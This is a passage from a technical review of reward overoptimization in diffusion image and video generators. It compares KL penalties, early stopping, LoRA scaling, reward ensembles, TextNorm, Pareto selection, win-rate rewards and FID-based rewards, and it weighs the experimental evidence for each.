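The ceiling was essential. When Su and colleagues updated the reward model but gave the generator a fixed target score, dynamic degree first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell to between 17 and 19. The generator can therefore drift toward static videos even when the reward model keeps learning. In a shorter comparison from a shared starting point, the fixed target reduced dynamic degree to 57, while matching the real video's score kept it at 69. Adding the term for similar features raised dynamic degree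 by another 12 to 15 points.

The full method raised the VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92 and the VBench-2.0 total from 56.3 to 58.0 in about two hours on four GPUs. Its scores for individual qualities differ between the main table and the appendix. The main table gives a dynamic degree of 86.7 and an imaging quality of 64.4, while the appendix lists 82 to 85 and about 61 for the full method's two settings. In both, the videos move more than the original model's but have lower imaging quality. Su's team think the generator picks up the look of its lower-resolution training videos and copies their camera movement. If so, some of the added motion comes from imitating real videos rather than from a better reward.

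## Keeping the model near its starting point

Many remedies for overoptimization limit how far fine-tuning can move the generator from the reference model. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether the most common limit, the KL penalty, does anything that stopping training earlier wouldn't.

### What the penalty measures

Nobody can directly compute the KL divergence between two models' finished images, but the divergence between their denoising paths has a simple formula. Each denoising step draws from a bell curve, and both models use the same width σₜ, so their curves differ only in the mean. For a result x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

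log(p_θ / p_ref) = (‖x − μ_ref‖² − ‖x − μ_θ‖²) / (2σₜ²)

A sample from the fine-tuned model has the form x = μ_θ + σₜε. With d = μ_θ − μ_ref, the ratio becomes

(‖d‖² + 2σₜ d · ε) / (2σₜ²)

The noise ε averages to zero, which leaves ‖d‖² / (2σₜ²) as the divergence of one step. Logarithms add up along a path, and the starting noise cancels because both models draw it from the same distribution. The total is therefore

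KL(paths) = E[ Σₜ ‖μ_θ(xₜ, t, c) − μ_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖² / (2σₜ²) ]

where the average runs over paths from the fine-tuned model.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used this sum as a training penalty in *DPOK* and proved the upper bound mentioned earlier, that the distribution of finished images can't diverge from the original model's by more than the sum. But the sum can be large even when that distribution hasn't changed. Suppose each step only adds noise with the same standard deviation, and fine-tuning shifts the latent by one standard deviation at one step and back again at the next. The finished images have the same distribution as before, but the penalty is ½ + ½ = 1.

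The penalty depends on the size of a change, not on its effect on the picture. A shift of four step widths adds 8 to the divergence whether it is spread over the whole latent or concentrated in a single number. The penalty for diversity collapse is also small. If a model keeps only 1 percent of its former range of images, in their old proportions, the divergence between the old and new distributions of finished images is log 100, or about 4.6. A reward gain of more than 4.6β outweighs that penalty.

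Implementations simplify the penalty. One part of its exact gradient reduces the fine-tuned model's disagreement with the original at the latents it visits, and the other steers it away from latents where later steps would disagree. DPOK leaves out the second part to save computation, and Fan and colleagues found that the first worked well alone.

*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the squared difference between the next latents that the two models draw from the same noisy image. On average this equals ‖d‖² plus a constant, so its gradient is 2σₜ² times that of the KL divergence. With one weight for all steps, the penalty is therefore weaker than a true KL penalty wherever σₜ is small. *VARD* combines this penalty with a value network that predicts the final reward from a noisy latent. The generator follows the value network's gradient at every step, so the reward doesn't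 need to be differentiable. The value network also has to be trained throughout, because its predictions become outdated as the generator changes.

### The first tests

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward with a policy gradient. They tested the penalty on one prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Some images from the model trained without the penalty had oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes, while the model trained with it scored high on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score. The test used only 50 images per model.

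The penalty helped less in reward-weighted training on 20,000 images from the original model, where it reduced the oversaturation but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan's team attribute the difference to the images on which each method applies the penalty. Policy-gradient training applies it to new images from the current model, while reward-weighted training applies it to the fixed set, which contains no images from the updated model.

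They also trained on two larger sets of prompts. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 image captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 DrawBench prompts, and the aesthetic score rose by 0.04 on both. These results show that penalized training can work on many prompts, but not that the penalty was necessary, because the only comparison is with the original model.

Staying close to the original model also preserves its mistakes. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning on ImageReward made the model draw flowers instead and raised the score from −0.52 to 1.12. A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model would have prevented this correction.

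Longer training runs give stronger evidence for limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. *PRDP* (2024) describes a method with a built-in KL term and compares it with DDPO, which has none, over 250 epochs of training on the LAION aesthetic score. DDPO ended up with similar images for all 45 animal prompts, while PRDP's images still matched their prompts. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) reports that DDPO reached the highest reward but moved far from the true data distribution, while DPOK stayed closer but reached a lower reward.

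### Is it just early stopping?

For fine-tuning with ImageReward, Black and colleagues used four prompts from the DPOK paper. DDPO scored higher on them without a KL penalty than DPOK had with one, though the training settings differed and both runs were short. Black and colleagues also raised a more general doubt, which they credit to a study of language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, that a KL penalty may in practice be equivalent to early stopping.

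An idealized model of training shows why this is plausible. Suppose that, without any penalty, the log-probability of each image rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After training for a time τ, each log-probability has changed by τ · r plus a number that is the same for every image. So

p ∝ p_ref · exp(τ · r)

This is exactly the best distribution under a KL penalty with β = 1/τ. For example, stopping at time 4 gives the same model as training to the end with β = 0.25. The three penalized columns in the earlier example of natural, stylized and oversaturated images could also be snapshots of one unpenalized run at times 1, 2 and 4.

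In a real generator, all images depend on the same weights, so an update that raises the reward also changes things the reward doesn't measure. A penalty counteracts these side effects and early stopping doesn't, so at the same reward, a penalized model could be better than one stopped early. In the Flow-GRPO runs on GenEval, the penalty preserved image quality at equal accuracy, which suggests that this is possible.

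*iADD* (2026) also controls for reward, comparing the diversity of several methods at a fixed reward and their reward at a fixed diversity. Its results are less favorable to the penalty. A variant with a DPOK-style penalty resisted reward hacking better but didn't match the paper's own method, which has no penalty. So a penalty can be more effective than early stopping but less effective than a different training method.

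### Scaling down the LoRA weights

Clark and colleagues compared a KL penalty and early stopping with a simpler remedy, which is to multiply the LoRA correction BA by a number between 0 and 1. This moves the model part of the way back to the original without further training, and the user can choose a different number for each image.

"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" compares early stopping, a KL penalty and LoRA scaling, which multiplies the LoRA weights by a factor below 1. The paper trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and used PickScore to measure how well the gains carried over. It tested a series of checkpoints for early stopping and trained several models with different penalty weights for the KL penalty. LoRA scaling worked best. The paper later scaled the LoRA weights of its large multi-reward model by 0.75 to reduce overfitting.

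This isn't a strong test of the KL penalty, because Clark's team applied it only to the noise estimate at the last denoising step, although fine-tuning changes all the steps. PickScore is also closely related to HPSv2, and no people rated the images. The result is still useful to developers, because LoRA scaling takes almost no computation and they can check several settings in a few minutes.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a theoretical reason for scaling. Let θ* be the fine-tuned weights, θ₀ the original ones and H the curvature of the training loss around θ*. If the loss is a simple bowl, adding a penalty of strength a for moving away from θ₀, shaped by the same curvature, moves the minimum to the point where

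H(θ − θ*) + a · H(θ − θ₀) = 0

The solution is θ = θ₀ + (θ* − θ₀) / (1 + a), which scales the LoRA update by 1/(1 + a). A factor of 0.75 corresponds to a = 1/3. The argument assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the bowl shape extends back to the original weights, which is doubtful after a long run.

### A proof that the images collapse

Jena and colleagues also prove what they call the inevitability of reward hacking. They assume that the generator can represent any distribution of images and that training maximizes only the average reward. The average can't exceed the highest reward any image gets, and it reaches that maximum only if every output gets that reward. If one image is best for a prompt, the optimal generator makes only that image. If several tie, any mixture of them is equally good.

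By the same argument, dropout in the reward model can't prevent collapse even when the score isn't linear, because the reward averaged over dropout is still a fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image.

The proof shows that a better reward model alone won't preserve variety if the objective is only the average score. Even if the proxy reward were identical to the gold reward, the generator would still collapse onto the best possible image, so the proof doesn't show that the resulting image is bad. Overoptimization in the sense of a falling gold reward also requires an error in the proxy. The proof also doesn't predict how far a real run will collapse, since training stops early and LoRA limits which distributions the model can reach.

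Jena's team then compared ways of preserving variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, each trained with DRaFT-1 on PickScore or HPSv2. Tuning the KL penalty took a lot of compute. On PickScore, SDXL looked good with a penalty weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at weights that high and did best at 0.1. Each weight needed a separate 32-GPU-hour run, so testing all eight took 256 GPU hours for each combination of generator and reward.

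They also argue that a KL penalty and LoRA scaling restrain the wrong steps. Variety needs protection in the early steps, which set the layout, while late steps could safely follow the reward. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance (AIG), blends the two models' estimates during sampling:

estimate = γ(t) · (original model) + (1 − γ(t)) · (fine-tuned model)

The weight γ(t) falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. Like LoRA scaling, AIG needs no additional training, but it requires estimates from both models at most steps.

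To measure variety, the team generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the original model's images. Besides FID, they used a spectral distance that compares only the spread of the two sets. In the earlier one-dimensional example, halving the standard deviation produced the same FID as shifting the mean by 0.5. The spectral distance is 0.56 for the narrower set and zero for the shifted one.

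AIG gave the best combinations of reward and diversity on the models trained on PickScore, and its lead was smaller on those trained on HPSv2. The order of the other methods depended on the reward, so neither LoRA scaling nor the KL penalty is reliably better than the other. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty after PickScore training, while the KL penalty seemed better after HPSv2 training. Clark's team had found LoRA scaling better on HPSv2, but they measured PickScore instead of diversity and used a different form of the penalty.

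In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred AIG to plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality. The participants didn't compare AIG with LoRA scaling or a KL penalty. AIG did little to improve how well images matched their prompts. Jena's team suggest that if the original model has already laid out the wrong number of objects, the fine-tuned model takes over too late to correct it.

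### Does a fixed penalty waste learning?

A penalty that preserves the reference model's good behavior also slows the learning of new behavior. At the penalized optimum, two images with equal rewards keep the relative frequency they had under the reference model. If the reference model produced one of them ten times less often, that image needs a reward advantage of β · log 10, or about 2.3β, to become equally common. This is a drawback when the rarer image is the only one that follows the prompt.

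The strength of the penalty also changes during training, even when its weight is fixed. The penalty has little effect at first, because the fine-tuned model is nearly identical to the original, but later it can dominate the loss. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026), which fine-tunes models that draw an object from several viewpoints, reports that KL divergence correlated with overoptimization during training. Its method normalizes the penalty so that it favors low-divergence images from the start.

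*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a large penalty makes training more stable but can slow it down. Its method adjusts the penalty for each image according to the image's reward, and uses the original model with classifier-free guidance as the reference. Some methods generate training images without guidance, but the original model can be much weaker that way than the guided version people use, so a penalty toward the unguided model pulls the generator toward worse images.

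He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, make the most detailed case against a fixed penalty. They argue that only images with misleadingly high rewards need one. To find such images, GARDO ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Its uncertainty score is

U = w(training reward) − average of w(other scorers)

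where w is the share of the batch that the image beats. An image that beats 95 percent of the batch on text recognition, but only 30 and 20 percent on the other scorers, gets 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest values, about 10 percent of them.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, measured with features from DINOv3, a general vision network. A high-scoring image that nearly duplicates another therefore gets little reinforcement. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged so that it doesn't reward low-scoring images for being unusual.

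The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 updates on GenEval or 600 on text recognition. The runs with the fixed penalty used β = 0.01 and omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Score on the trained task | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.58 (text) | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
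| GenEval, fixed penalty | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, fixed penalty | 0.86 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. HPSv3 is the fairest measure in the table because GARDO used ImageReward to help choose which images to penalize, and its diversity step directly encouraged varied images. On GenEval, GARDO's HPSv3 score was still below the original model's, while the fixed penalty improved it. Without any penalty, omitting the division by the standard deviation raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

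The comparison uses equal numbers of updates rather than equal task scores. With longer training, Flow-GRPO eventually reached the full score with a fixed penalty. The evidence therefore shows that a fixed penalty slows training, but not that GARDO produces a better model in the end.

He and colleagues also tested whether a penalty prevents the generator from learning to do something the original model couldn't. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten and eleven.

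| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly limited learning. The weaker one reduced accuracy on the trained task by 21 points but barely changed it on the new counts, so some of the learning it prevented may have been specific to the training prompts.

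Replacing the reference is also risky because it removes any fixed limit on how far the model can move. As with DAV's repeated rounds, k stages that each reached the penalized optimum would be equivalent to one stage with β/k. In the example with oversaturated images, four stages at the fairly safe β = 1 would give the same bad result as one stage at β = 0.25. GARDO therefore depends on its two other scorers to catch exploits, and an image that fools all three rewards would escape the penalty. When the text-recognition run continued to 1,400 updates, accuracy rose to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

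### Staying close to real images instead

DDRL, a method that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, uses real data as the anchor in place of the reference model. It adds the penalty

α · KL(p_data ‖ p_θ)

to the reinforcement learning loss. Expanding the divergence gives a constant minus the average of log p_θ(x) over real images, so reducing it means making the real images more probable. Ordinary denoising training approximately does this. This is the direction of divergence that DAV uses, which heavily penalizes leaving out whole groups of images. The penalty even becomes infinite if the model can no longer produce some kind of image in the data.

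The survey reports that DDRL's developers tested it with more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, but these figures don't measure how much it helps.

Earlier results suggest that the choice of data and its weight in training matter. Fan and colleagues tried a penalty in the same direction during reward-weighted training, using the original generator's images as the data, but even a large weight didn't improve visual quality much. In video experiments by Su and colleagues, continued training on real clips also didn't stop the loss of motion.

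## Changing the reward: ensembles, mixtures and confidence

Limiting how much the generator can change does not fix flaws in the reward. Researchers have also tried to repair the reward itself, usually by combining several scorers or changing what the scorers measure.

### When averaging helps

The simplest combination of k rewards is a mean ensemble:

r_mean(x, c) = (1/k) · Σᵢ rᵢ(x, c)

Averaging rewards reduces their independent errors but not their shared ones. In the earlier example of two rewards with a shared error, selecting images so that one reward rose by 1 point raised the gold reward by 0.50. Selecting them so that the mean of the two rewards rises by 1 point would raise the gold reward by 0.56, because averaging halves the variance of the independent errors. Averaging an unlimited number of such rewards would increase this gain only to 0.63, because the shared error would remain.

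A second formula subtracts a penalty when the rewards disagree:

r_penalized = r_mean − λ · (1/k) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r_mean)²

An invented example with two rewards and λ = 0.1 shows what each formula catches:

| Picture | Gold reward | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Oversaturated | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Glossy, with an object missing | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

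Reward 1 alone would rank the oversaturated picture first. Both formulas rank it below the good one because reward 2 scores it correctly. Neither formula corrects the score of the glossy picture, because both rewards overrate it equally.

The penalty matters more as training continues. If reward 1 for the oversaturated picture climbed from 9 to 12, the mean would reach 7.5 and exceed the good picture's score, so averaging would only delay the exploit. With the penalty, the oversaturated picture can't score above 5.5 however high reward 1 goes, because the penalty grows with the square of the disagreement. However, a good picture also loses points when one of the rewards scores it too low.

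### TextNorm

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, used both formulas together with a check on each reward model's confidence. Their method, TextNorm, scores an image against the user's prompt c₀ and also against near-miss prompts c₁ to c_m. If the user asked for two dogs, the near misses might be "three dogs" and "three cats". A softmax then gives the user's prompt its share of the total:

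r_norm(x, c₀) = exp(r(x, c₀)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, cⱼ)/τ)

The sum includes c₀, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in score affect the normalized reward. If the picture scores almost as high for "three dogs" as for the original prompt, the reward model has low confidence in the count, and the normalized reward is low. Simple rules can generate the near misses for counting prompts. For more complicated prompts, a language model writes them from examples of common generator mistakes.

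The softmax also cancels anything that raises all the scores equally. Suppose a picture scores 2 for the user's prompt and 1 and 0 for two similar but incorrect prompts. With τ = 1, its normalized reward is 0.67. If saturated color added 3 points to every score, the result would still be 0.67. But a bonus for good composition would cancel in the same way, so TextNorm does little to reward picture quality beyond matching the prompt.

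To compare rewards with human judgment, Kim's team built a benchmark called TIA2. It has 550 prompts, of which 150 ask for a specific number of objects, 300 ask for two different objects and 100 come from existing general collections. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made 50 images for each prompt, 27,500 in all. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority vote set its label. The table gives each reward's AUROC, averaged over prompts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

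| Reward | General prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

The TextNorm row combines ImageReward and PickScore, so the near-miss prompts don't account for all of its gain. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone reached an AUROC of 0.764. Normalizing it with near misses raised this to 0.780, and adding the ensemble raised it to 0.822. Normalizing with random prompts instead of near misses lowered AUROC to 0.641. The ablation doesn't include an ensemble without near misses, which might have done nearly as well. Kim's team also lightly tuned TextNorm's settings on the benchmark.

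Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with TextNorm on 30 of the prompts and had three annotators compare the results with the original model and with models trained on ImageReward or PickScore. After supervised fine-tuning on the ten images out of 100 per prompt that each reward scored highest, TextNorm won about twice as often on prompt match, with similar image quality. With DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, the gain in prompt match was larger, but image quality suffered. They suspect that DDPO, the stronger optimizer, favored prompt match because their annotators had mainly judged that. TextNorm with DDPO therefore seems to have shifted the damage to image quality, which the reward barely measured.

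### Weighted mixtures and Pareto selection

Developers who want several qualities at once usually combine rewards in a weighted sum, but differences in scale can distort the weighting. In the earlier cross-reward table for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, PickScore varied by 0.72 between models and HPSv2 by 0.005, so an equally weighted sum would depend almost entirely on PickScore. Multi-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, standardizes each reward within the group before adding them. The weights then control how much each reward counts, but at equal weight, a reward that barely distinguishes the images counts as much as one that separates them clearly.

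Mixing rewards can help when one reward penalizes the damage that optimizing another causes. In *Pref-GRPO*, training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 alone lowered its score on UniGenBench, a 600-prompt test of prompt matching, from 61.3 to 58.8. Adding CLIP similarity to the reward raised the score to 61.8 but only partly reduced the reward hacking visible in the images.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot*, tried to avoid choosing weights for their four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, CLIP similarity and the probability that a picture evokes positive feelings. When they trained on weighted sums, the aesthetic score rose while the score for positive feelings fell. Parrot instead trains only on the images in a batch that no other image dominates, and gives the rest a reward of zero. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. In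 batches of 256, about 20 to 30 percent of the images were not dominated.

This selection doesn't protect against exploits. An image with the highest score on any single reward always passes, however badly it does on the rest. In the example with three pictures, the oversaturated one passes because its 9 is the highest score on reward 1. The glossy picture dominates the good one, so training would discard the good picture and reinforce the oversaturated and glossy ones.

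Parrot's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are still encouraging. Training only the image generator raised all four scores, with the aesthetic score going from 0.58 to 0.71. A model trained with DPOK on an equally weighted sum reached 0.58, but it scored almost the same as the original model on every measure, so its lower score may be due more to weak training than to the way the rewards were combined. The full version of Parrot also trains a language model to expand the user's prompt. Its CLIP similarity to the original prompt fell from 0.23 to 0.17, yet people shown images for 100 prompts chose it most often on all four qualities, including prompt match. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the rewards limits how well the method works.

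### Weak rewards in the mixture

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, found that the choice of rewards matters a great deal. They combined CLIP similarity, the preference model HPS, and their own earlier rewards ICT and HP. On pairs of images ranked by people, CLIP agreed with the human choice 60 percent of the time, HPS 73 percent, and ICT and HP about 88 percent. After 400 updates on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7 percent and ICT by 6 percent, while HPS had fallen by 3 percent and HP by 4 percent.

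Their method generates 50 images per prompt before training and finds those that no other image dominates, meaning that no other scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The scores of these images become the prompt's targets. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance, then pairs new images with the targets, and training moves the new images' scores toward them. At intervals, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Once only the two strong rewards remain, training uses better images from the current batch as targets.

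Ba and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises partly because earlier methods aim for the same maximum reward on every prompt, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. But in a plain loss of the form "constant minus reward", the constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the practical advantage of per-prompt targets is probably that they give training a stopping point.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with each approach and counted how often the fine-tuned model's images beat the original model's on all four rewards, and how often they lost on all four. If each reward were an independent coin flip, each of these outcomes would occur about 6 percent of the time.

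| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HP alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Four rewards, best weights tried | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Four merged models, equal weights | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Ba's method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

None of the weighted mixtures beat the original on all four rewards more often than HP alone did. Dropping weak rewards seems to account for much of the method's gain. With the precomputed targets but no GPT-4o check, the method beat the original on all four rewards only 7.4 percent of the time. Adding the check raised this to 14.9 percent.

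Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred Ba's method to the original generator 76 percent of the time, to the best weighted mixture 80 percent of the time and to HP alone 61 percent of the time. The annotators didn't compare the mixture with the original directly, but these figures don't suggest that the mixture was better. Adding a weak reward to a mixture can therefore cause new failures.

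### Merging models trained on different rewards

A "reward soup" combines the models instead of the rewards. The developer trains one LoRA correction Δᵢ per reward and averages them afterward:

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · Δᵢ

The weights wᵢ can change later without retraining. With four rewards and equal weights, each correction is applied at a quarter of its full strength, so some of the protection may come from LoRA scaling rather than the mixture.

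In Ba's experiments, the soups did slightly worse than the weighted mixtures on the joint measures, and annotators preferred Ba's method to the equal-weight soup 74 percent of the time. The soup figures are hard to interpret because a merge of only the ICT and HP models beat the original on HPS for 83 percent of images, although neither model alone did so for more than 57 percent.

### Win rates in place of scores

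*Pref-GRPO* changes what the reward model is asked to do. For each prompt, the generator makes G images, and a vision-language judge compares them in pairs. An image's reward is its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of images that i beats) / (G − 1)

The paper attributes the method's stability partly to the wider spread of win rates, but GRPO's standardization cancels the effect of that spread. The benefit comes from limiting outliers, as with SoliReward's ties. If the judge ranks a group of eight samples consistently, the winner's advantage is 1.5, no matter how much better it is than the rest. With ordinary scores, the winner's advantage could reach 2.6.

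Small errors can still matter. In the earlier group of four nearly equal images, overrating the third by 0.04 raised its advantage by 1.18. With win rates, the same error swaps the ranks of the top two images and changes the third's advantage by 0.89, though it changes nothing in the group with widely spaced scores.

The paper fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on several rewards, including UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores one image at a time. In a useful control, it turned those same scores into win rates:

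| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

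Training on UnifiedReward's scores made the images unnaturally dark. Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the darkening but added less than a point on UniGenBench. The other five points came from using the pairwise judge. Relative rewards therefore seem to help with stability, while most of the measured gain in prompt matching comes from a better judge.

All three measures on the right also rose in the runs that produced dark or oversaturated images, so they can't show that the pairwise version avoids these problems. The evidence that it does is a set of sample images, which kept FLUX's original look during long training. Switching to win rates would not remove a consistent bias. If the judge always prefers the darker of two pictures, the darkest one wins every comparison. Random errors do less harm. When the researchers reversed 10 percent of the judge's decisions, the UniGenBench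 score fell only to 67.9.

The comparisons increase the computing time per update from about 3 seconds to 7 for groups of eight, and from about 5 seconds to 22 for groups of 16.

### Larger reward models

Deng and colleagues suggested using a larger reward model to guard against overfitting. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this at ByteDance with vision-language models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. The reward model receives a new image and a reference image for the same prompt, along with instructions on what to judge. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. The references are the best of up to 16 images the generator made before reward training.

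Wu's team used ReFL to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's own generator. People then scored the images out of 100 on whether they contained the main elements of their prompts.

| | No reward training | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data | – | 69.1% | 69.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, prompt match | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
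| Seedream 3.0, prompt match | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

The reward model's size made more difference than whether it gave an ordinary score or a yes-or-no comparison. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, switching from the score to the comparison raised Seedream's result only from 80.7 to 81.6. Training the reward model to explain its decisions added another two points.

Wu and colleagues state that they resolve reward hacking, mainly because rewards stayed varied late in training with the largest model but converged early with the smallest ones. This evidence is indirect, since rewards also converge when most answers approach a certain "yes", and they can stay varied because some prompts remain difficult or training hasn't finished. The human ratings are stronger evidence, but they cover only how well outputs match the prompt. Aesthetics and motion are left to future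 work, so the results don't show whether reward hacking damaged those instead.

### Scoring a whole set of images

All these rewards score images one at a time or in small comparisons, so a generator can still get a high reward by repeating one successful picture. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses FID as the reward. FID compares whole sets of images, so a generator that repeated even its best picture would score badly.

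Computing FID normally requires about 50,000 images, and a single score for the whole set gives little information about which images improved it. Li's team therefore keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, swap 50 of them for new ones of the same classes, and compute the FID of the changed pool. All 50 new images receive the negative of that FID as their reward. Every ten updates, the current model generates a new pool.

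They fine-tuned SiT, a generator that takes one of 1,000 object classes instead of a written prompt. Training used no KL penalty, and FID improved from 8.30 to 5.77. When they trained the same model on ImageReward until the score stopped rising, FID worsened to 34.26, and the images came to look alike and developed rainbow patterns.

FID isn't a fair measure for that comparison because one of the models was trained on it. The same distance computed with features from DINOv2, a different vision network, also improved, from 230 to 165. Of two measures of how much of the real data the generator covers, one rose 2.9 percent and the other fell 3.5 percent. The reward thus avoided the obvious collapse but didn't clearly increase variety.

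Further training reversed some of the gain, with FID rising from 5.77 after 450 updates to 6.04 after 500. With the 50 denoising steps used in training, instead of the 250 used for the main results, FID was best after 100 updates. Li and colleagues think the model adapts to the shorter sampling procedure rather than overfitting in general.

They also used the reward to choose only eight weights for merging checkpoints from one model's original training. This lowered FID from 3.74 to 3.52 on a small generator and from 2.57 to 2.52 on a larger one. Adjusting so few weights leaves little room to exploit the reward or improve the model.

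No people rated the images in either experiment, and FID doesn't always agree with human judgment. For example, it can't detect a flaw that leaves the mean and spread of the features unchanged. Extending the method to written prompts would require a suitable reference set, which is harder to build without fixed classes.

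## What overoptimized images look like

Whether a different reward would remove a visible fault depends on how the fault arose. Some faults raise the score, so training pushes the generator toward them, while others hardly affect it, so training does little to remove them and may add them by accident. In their survey, Liu and colleagues sort faults by appearance into over-stylization and deformation. This roughly matches the division by cause, since stylization usually raises the score and deformation usually has little effect on it.

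The regularized objective makes this more precise. Let s be the share of a generator's images that have some fault, and let λ = 1/β measure how hard training pushes toward the reward. For the ideal distribution p ∝ p_ref · exp(λr),

ds/dλ = s · (average reward of faulty images − average reward of all images)

Reward optimization makes a fault more common if images with that fault score above average, even if the fault doesn't cause the higher scores. For example, a crowded scene might score well for its richness but also contain more hands that the model can draw incorrectly. In principle, a fault unrelated to the score stays as common as it was before, though real training can still spread it as a side effect.

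| Visible fault | Rewards that produced it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated, overexposed or tinted color | HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward | Raises it |
| Oversharpened edges, dense texture | HPSv2, PickScore | Raises it in part, but much of the fault is a side effect of training |
| One repeated face or style | HPSv2.1, PickScore, LAION aesthetic predictor | Raises it if the reward favors one look for every prompt |
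| Plain scenes centered on the requested objects | Detectors, prompt-matching judges, CLIP similarity | Little penalty, and sometimes a gain |
| Lettering that fills the picture | Text recognition | Probably raises it, because large letters are easy to read |
| Duplicated limbs, fused objects | Preference models, detectors and judges alike | Usually little |

### Color and light

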